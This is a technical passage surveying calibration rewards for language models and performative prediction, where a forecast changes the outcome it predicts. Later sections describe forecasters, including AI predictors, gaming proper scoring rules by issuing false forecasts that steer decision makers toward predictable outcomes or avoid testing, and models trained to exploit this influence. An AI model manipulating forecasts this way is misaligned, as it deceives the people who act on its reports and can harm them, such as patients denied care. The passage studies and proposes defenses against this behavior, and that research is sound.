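Rewards with the same optimum can still penalize overstatement and understatement differently. If p is 0.5, stating 0.7 or 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the hybrid, stating 0.7 lowers it by 0.055 and stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues constructed a family of rewards, ranging from ones that penalize understatement more to ones that penalize overstatement more. The more a reward penalized overstatement, the lower the trained model's average confidence generally was relative to its accuracy. The exception was one model on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the accuracy figures.

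*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) changes the reward's optimum. Its model states one confidence in its answer, q, and another in its reasoning, r. The reward is RLCR's minus a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right, or minus a multiple of r² if it is wrong. The added penalty is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

This reward isn't proper for q. The second penalty pulls r down, and the first then pulls q toward r. If both multiples equal λ, the best report is

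q = p/(1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 1, a model whose answer has a 0.7 chance of being right should state about 0.58.

The method nevertheless did better than RLCR in the reported tests. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.28. But a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions will look better calibrated after anything that lowers its confidence. Neither model's confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on those questions, which suggests that the gain came mostly from lowering confidence overall.

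The new reward also gave higher accuracy than RLCR. On mathematics, the Llama model got 59.5% right after training for correctness alone, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with the new reward. RLCR's seven-point drop from correctness-only training is much larger than the drops that Damani and colleagues found, so how much accuracy RLCR loses seems to depend on the model.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

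Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a model that lists K different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared loss:

Σᵢ yᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

The loss is additive over events, with one event for each listed answer, namely that this answer is right. If answer i has a chance pᵢ of being right, the expected reward is

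Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]

Each confidence appears only in its own term, so qᵢ = pᵢ is best whatever the other confidences are. This holds whether at most one answer can be right or several can. When qᵢ = pᵢ, an answer contributes pᵢ(1 − 1/K) + pᵢ²/K to the expected reward. This rises with pᵢ, so the expected reward is highest when the model lists the answers most likely to be right. With K = 1, the reward is the same as RLCR's.

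When only one answer can be right, Puri and colleagues also reward the model if its confidences sum to at most 1. This doesn't discourage honest confidences, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't sum to more than 1. They may sum to less, since the model may not have listed the right answer.

When several answers can be right, this reward, like any sum over marginal probabilities, does not capture whether the answers tend to be correct together. If two diagnoses each have a 0.5 chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Puri and colleagues estimate this chance from the stated confidences by treating the answers as independent, which gives 0.75 here.

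They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that answered the same question three times. On a set of medical cases, the share of correct answers rose from 65% to 77%, and the three answers took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, the first answer on the list was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the average number of correct programs out of three rose from 0.89 to 1.38.

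The first answer's confidence was well calibrated on the medical cases, with an error of 0.01. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 under ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer.

The reward does penalize that habit. If three answers each have a 0.1 chance of being right, stating 1/3 for each lowers the expected reward by about 0.054. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model writes, and during training the model evidently wrote too few lists with lower totals for the habit to change.

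### Rewarding a sampled option

A model that outputs a probability for every option on a fixed list can be trained on Brier loss without scoring the whole list. The model samples one option according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 if that option is right and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave it.

Let pₐ be the probability of option a and yₐ its truth value, and write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The basic method of reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction of the reward times ∇ ln pₐ. Since pₐ∇ ln pₐ = ∇pₐ, the average over draws is

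Σₐ pₐ(yₐ − pₐ)∇ ln pₐ = Σₐ (yₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇ Σₐ (pₐ − yₐ)²

This is exactly half the step that training on Brier loss would take. In the football example, after a home win, the rewards for sampling "home win", "draw" and "away win" are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The average push on the home win's raw score is 0.19, while the Brier gradient for that score has a magnitude of 0.38.

Each draw checks only one option, but over many draws every option contributes a term to the Brier sum. Rewarding correctness without subtracting pₐ would train the model to put all its probability on the most likely option. Training on log loss in this way would require a reward of 1/pₐ for a correct option, which is very large when pₐ is small.

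The derivation treats the reward as a fixed number. If training also differentiated the pₐ inside the reward, it would maximize the expected reward itself, and the best report for an event with a 0.7 chance would be 0.6.

In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) give this derivation and credit the observation to the open project eve-rlcd. They note that the method is useful when only the result of the chosen action is known. For example, sending a court document to one department reveals whether that department was the right one but, if it was not, does not reveal which one was. When the correct label is known, Brier loss gives the same average gradient without sampling noise, so they train their own model directly on proper losses.

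*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested how much the noise matters by training two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that chooses among listed options. The comparison version learned from the correct labels for all 1,000 training steps, using the sum of log loss and Brier loss. The other used those labels for 200 steps and then switched to the sampled reward, with 32 draws for each item.

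On 10,027 test decisions, the model trained with the sampled reward had 71.7% accuracy and the one trained on the labels had 72.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The sampled-reward model had lower calibration error (0.076 compared with 0.093), but it gave confident answers to more of the questions whose key evidence was missing (21.6% compared with 17.5%). The label-trained model also used a different loss, log loss, so these differences may come from the change of loss rather than from the sampling.

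To reduce noise, Gan and colleagues subtract the average reward of the 32 draws from each reward, which only multiplies the average step by 31/32. Many implementations then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two options, the update would then depend only on which option earned more and how often the model drew each one. Gan and colleagues leave the division out because the size of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome would no longer affect the update, so the stated probability would not have its intended effect. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also leave it out.

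## When the forecast changes the outcome

Propriety assumes that a forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules listed this assumption explicitly. It holds for rain, but a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Computer scientists call such forecasts *performative*. When a forecast is performative, a strictly proper loss can reward a forecaster for announcing a probability they know will be wrong.

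### Why predictable events have lower losses

In the extreme case, an event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces. Every report x is then accurate, so its expected squared loss is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 for a report of 0.5, 0.09 for a report of 0.9, and 0 for a report of 0 or 1. The forecaster does best by making the event impossible or certain. Every strictly proper loss creates a similar incentive, because the expected loss of an honest report is a strictly concave function of the probability and is therefore lowest at an endpoint.

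Influence is usually only partial. Let p(x) be the event's probability once the forecaster has announced x. The expected squared loss is

p(x)(1 − p(x)) + (x − p(x))²

The squared gap penalizes inaccuracy, and the other term depends only on how predictable the event is. The forecaster normally can't change the other term, but a forecast that influences the outcome affects both terms.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI forecasting a bank run, with

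p(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

Three reports are accurate here (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), meaning that they are still right after readers have reacted to them. The table compares them with two inaccurate reports.

| Report | Chance of a run afterward | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

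Reporting that a run is certain scores best. That report is false, and it makes a run more than nine times as likely as the accurate forecast of 0.1 would. Under log loss, the best report is about 0.97, which makes the chance of a run about 0.94.

### How far the choice of loss can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper loss has this problem for some relationship between forecast and outcome, even when there is only one accurate report. The proof starts from the case where the probability always equals the report. Every report is then accurate, but some have a lower expected loss than others. If the influence is weakened very slightly, so that only one of the reports with a higher loss remains accurate, the expected losses change only slightly, and another report still has a lower expected loss. For example, if p(x) = 0.05 + 0.9x, the only accurate report is 0.5,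 with an expected squared loss of 0.25. Reporting 1 makes the probability 0.95 and has an expected squared loss of 0.05.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors. If G is the convex function behind the loss, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

x − p(x) = p′(x)G′(x)/G″(x)

The left side is the error in the best report, provided that report is not 0 or 1. On the right, p′(x) measures the forecaster's influence, G′(x) the gain from making the event more predictable, and G″(x) the penalty for inaccuracy. The error is zero only if p′(x) or G′(x) is zero at an accurate report. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this has probability zero when the smooth function p is drawn at random.

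For squared loss, the right side is p′(x)(x − ½), so the error is at most half the influence. Suppose a forecast that a film will be a hit draws some extra people to see it, so that the probability of a hit is p(x) = 0.7 + 0.2x. The only accurate report is 0.875, with an expected loss of 0.109. The report with the lowest expected loss is 1, which makes the probability 0.9 and the expected loss 0.1. The error is then 0.1, the largest possible with an influence of 0.2.

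With two outcomes, a different loss can make the error arbitrarily small. If G(x) = exp(Kx), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. For the film, K = 20 limits the error to 0.01, but the loss then puts about 22,000 times as much weight on a decision threshold of 0.75 as on one of 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes of any loss with such a guarantee grow exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential loss also still favors some accurate reports over others, such as a report near 0.9 over one near 0.1 in the bank example.

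With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast influences the outcome only weakly, the worst-case error under any proper loss is at least proportional to that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, they generated 1,000 random linear relationships between a forecast over five outcomes and the resulting probabilities, and found the best report under quadratic loss for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared gaps) was 0.10. Because the relationships were randomly generated, this average is weak evidence about real forecasts.

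Reducing each forecaster's influence also helps. If the public sees only a weighted average of many forecasts, the upper bound on each forecaster's error shrinks in proportion to that forecaster's weight. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits. Strictly proper rules do not deter manipulation in that model either, but a simple class of other rules does.

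### Forecasts for each possible action

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the chance of dying from 90% to 20%, so any forecast above 70% is too high and any other forecast is too low. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected squared loss, 0.13, but it leaves these patients without extra care.

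The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each action. If forecasts affect patients only through the choice of care, the chance of dying given each action is fixed, and the accurate forecasts are 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. An honest forecaster gets the patient extra care and expects a squared loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster who falsely claims that the chance of dying *with* extra care is 0.95 persuades the hospital to withhold it. The hospital then never tests that claim and scores only the accurate forecast of 0.9, which has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

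Hudson starts from a 2010 theorem by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that this problem has no solution when there is one forecaster, the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues add that if the decision maker can use any rule to choose an action from the forecasts, even the forecast for the action taken may be dishonest. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 under action A and 0.5 under action B, and the decision maker takes A only if the forecast for A is exactly 0.8. Honest forecasts lead to B and an expected squared loss of 0.25, so the forecaster can reduce the expected loss to 0.10 by reporting 0.8 for A, which leads the decision maker to take A.

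Boeken and colleagues discuss several ways out:

- The decision maker can choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the loss by the probability of the action taken. Each forecast then counts equally on average. But the hospital would have to withhold extra care from some patients who need it.
- The decision maker can reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out, for instance by whether the patient lives. The forecaster then wants the best action too, though many inaccurate forecasts would lead to the same choice. Someone also has to put a value on every outcome, which is often hard.
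- If the same situation occurs several times, the decision maker can estimate the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability and subtract it. With n cases under one action, a forecast x and an observed frequency f, the corrected squared loss is (x − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1). Its expected value is the squared error in the forecast alone, so steering toward predictable cases gains nothing.

### Scoring two predictors against each other

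Hudson's proposal removes the effect of unpredictability without repeated cases. Two predictors each forecast the result of every action. For the action taken, each one's score is its own loss minus its rival's, so one's gain is the other's loss. If the event has probability p and the forecasts are a and b, the expected difference in squared loss is

[(a − p)² + p(1 − p)] − [(b − p)² + p(1 − p)] = (a − p)² − (b − p)²

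When each of two predictors subtracts the other's loss from its own, the unpredictability term cancels. A more predictable action would help both equally, so only their relative accuracy matters. This works for any strictly proper loss. With more than two predictors, each subtracts the average loss of the others.

The decision maker also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. In the hospital example, suppose both predictors falsely say that the chance of dying with extra care is 0.95. Either could switch to the true 0.2, which would get the patient extra care and beat the rival by 0.75², or about 0.56. A predictor also loses by understating the chance of dying without extra care. If it says 0.1 and its rival says 0.9, the patient gets no extra care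 and the rival scores better.

Hudson proves that it is an *equilibrium* for every predictor to be honest, meaning that no predictor can improve its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and every predictor accurately forecasts that action's results. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, since small errors there don't lower a predictor's score, but a large enough error lets a rival raise its own score by getting that action chosen. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind can provide these guarantees.

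If the decision maker chooses at random among acceptable actions, the forecasts for all of those actions are accurate in equilibrium too. Unlike the earlier randomizing method, this never requires taking a disastrous action. In a stronger version, the decision maker tests any action on which the predictors disagree, which makes honesty strictly best for every action. But the slightest noise in the forecasts could lead the decision maker to take a terrible action.

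These theorems need the strong assumption that all the predictors know the true probabilities for every action. If the rival knows nothing and always forecasts 0.5, its squared loss is always 0.25. Subtracting this constant from the informed predictor's loss doesn't change its incentives, so it again gains by steering toward predictable actions. The equilibrium analysis also covers only changes by one predictor at a time. Two copies of a model that always changed their forecasts together would tie whatever they forecast, so the score would give them no reason to be accurate.

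#### What the toy experiments found

Hudson tested the idea with eight actions, eight outcomes and a randomly generated neural network that set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker was more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility according to the forecasts. Hudson trained the predictors with log loss and let the gradient include each forecast's effect on the decision, so that training would reward predictors for influencing it.

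Ordinary training under these conditions produced the most accurate forecasts for the chosen actions, because the model steered the decision maker toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility leveled off. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved both for the chosen actions and across all actions, and utility kept rising. Hudson got similar results by pairing the model with an exact copy held fixed during training, and by randomly switching off parts of the network to generate two slightly different forecasts.

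In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Training them to compete against an exact copy reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the decision from the gradient. This is expected from the algebra, because the influence term cancels when the two forecasts are identical, leaving the ordinary gradient. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and by more.

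The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for the main theorem. The decision maker gave every action some chance, so any forecast could be tested, although Hudson saw no major change after restricting the choice to actions with above-median expected utility. Both forecasts also came from the same network, so the experiments did not test the hard case of predictors with different knowledge.

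### Does training teach a model to seek influence?

A loss can reward influence without the training process teaching a model to seek it. Ordinary training takes the outcome y as given and differentiates the loss with respect to the report. For squared loss, the average gradient is

2(x − p(x))

which is zero only at an accurate report. The derivative of the expected loss has an additional term, p′(x)(1 − 2x), for the report's effect on the event. Ordinary training leaves this term out. In the film example it would therefore settle around the accurate 0.875, although a report of 1 has a lower expected loss. In the bank example, training that starts below 0.6 tends toward 0.1, and training that starts above 0.6 tends toward 0.9. The starting point decides between them, even if one would be far worse for the bank.

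When the event's probability equals the report, the average gradient is zero everywhere, so training doesn't pull the report toward certainty. With a constant learning rate, the report would still eventually drift to 0 or 1 by chance, and a report that began at 0.7 would have a 70% chance of ending at 1.

Other training methods do include the missing term. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the kind used to train models to state their confidence, reinforces whatever lowers the loss, including influence on the outcome. This is safe for questions with settled answers, such as trivia and mathematics problems, but training on live forecasts that people act on could reward manipulation. Searching over training settings and keeping the model with the lowest final loss has the same effect.

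Hudson adds that a model might learn to search for reports with good expected scores, and might then exploit its influence after deployment even if all its training data were historical. The experiments don't show how likely this is, because Hudson put the incentive into the gradient by hand. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good result. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* cautions that a system trained with outcomes held fixed may still affect them while finding a forecast that comes true.
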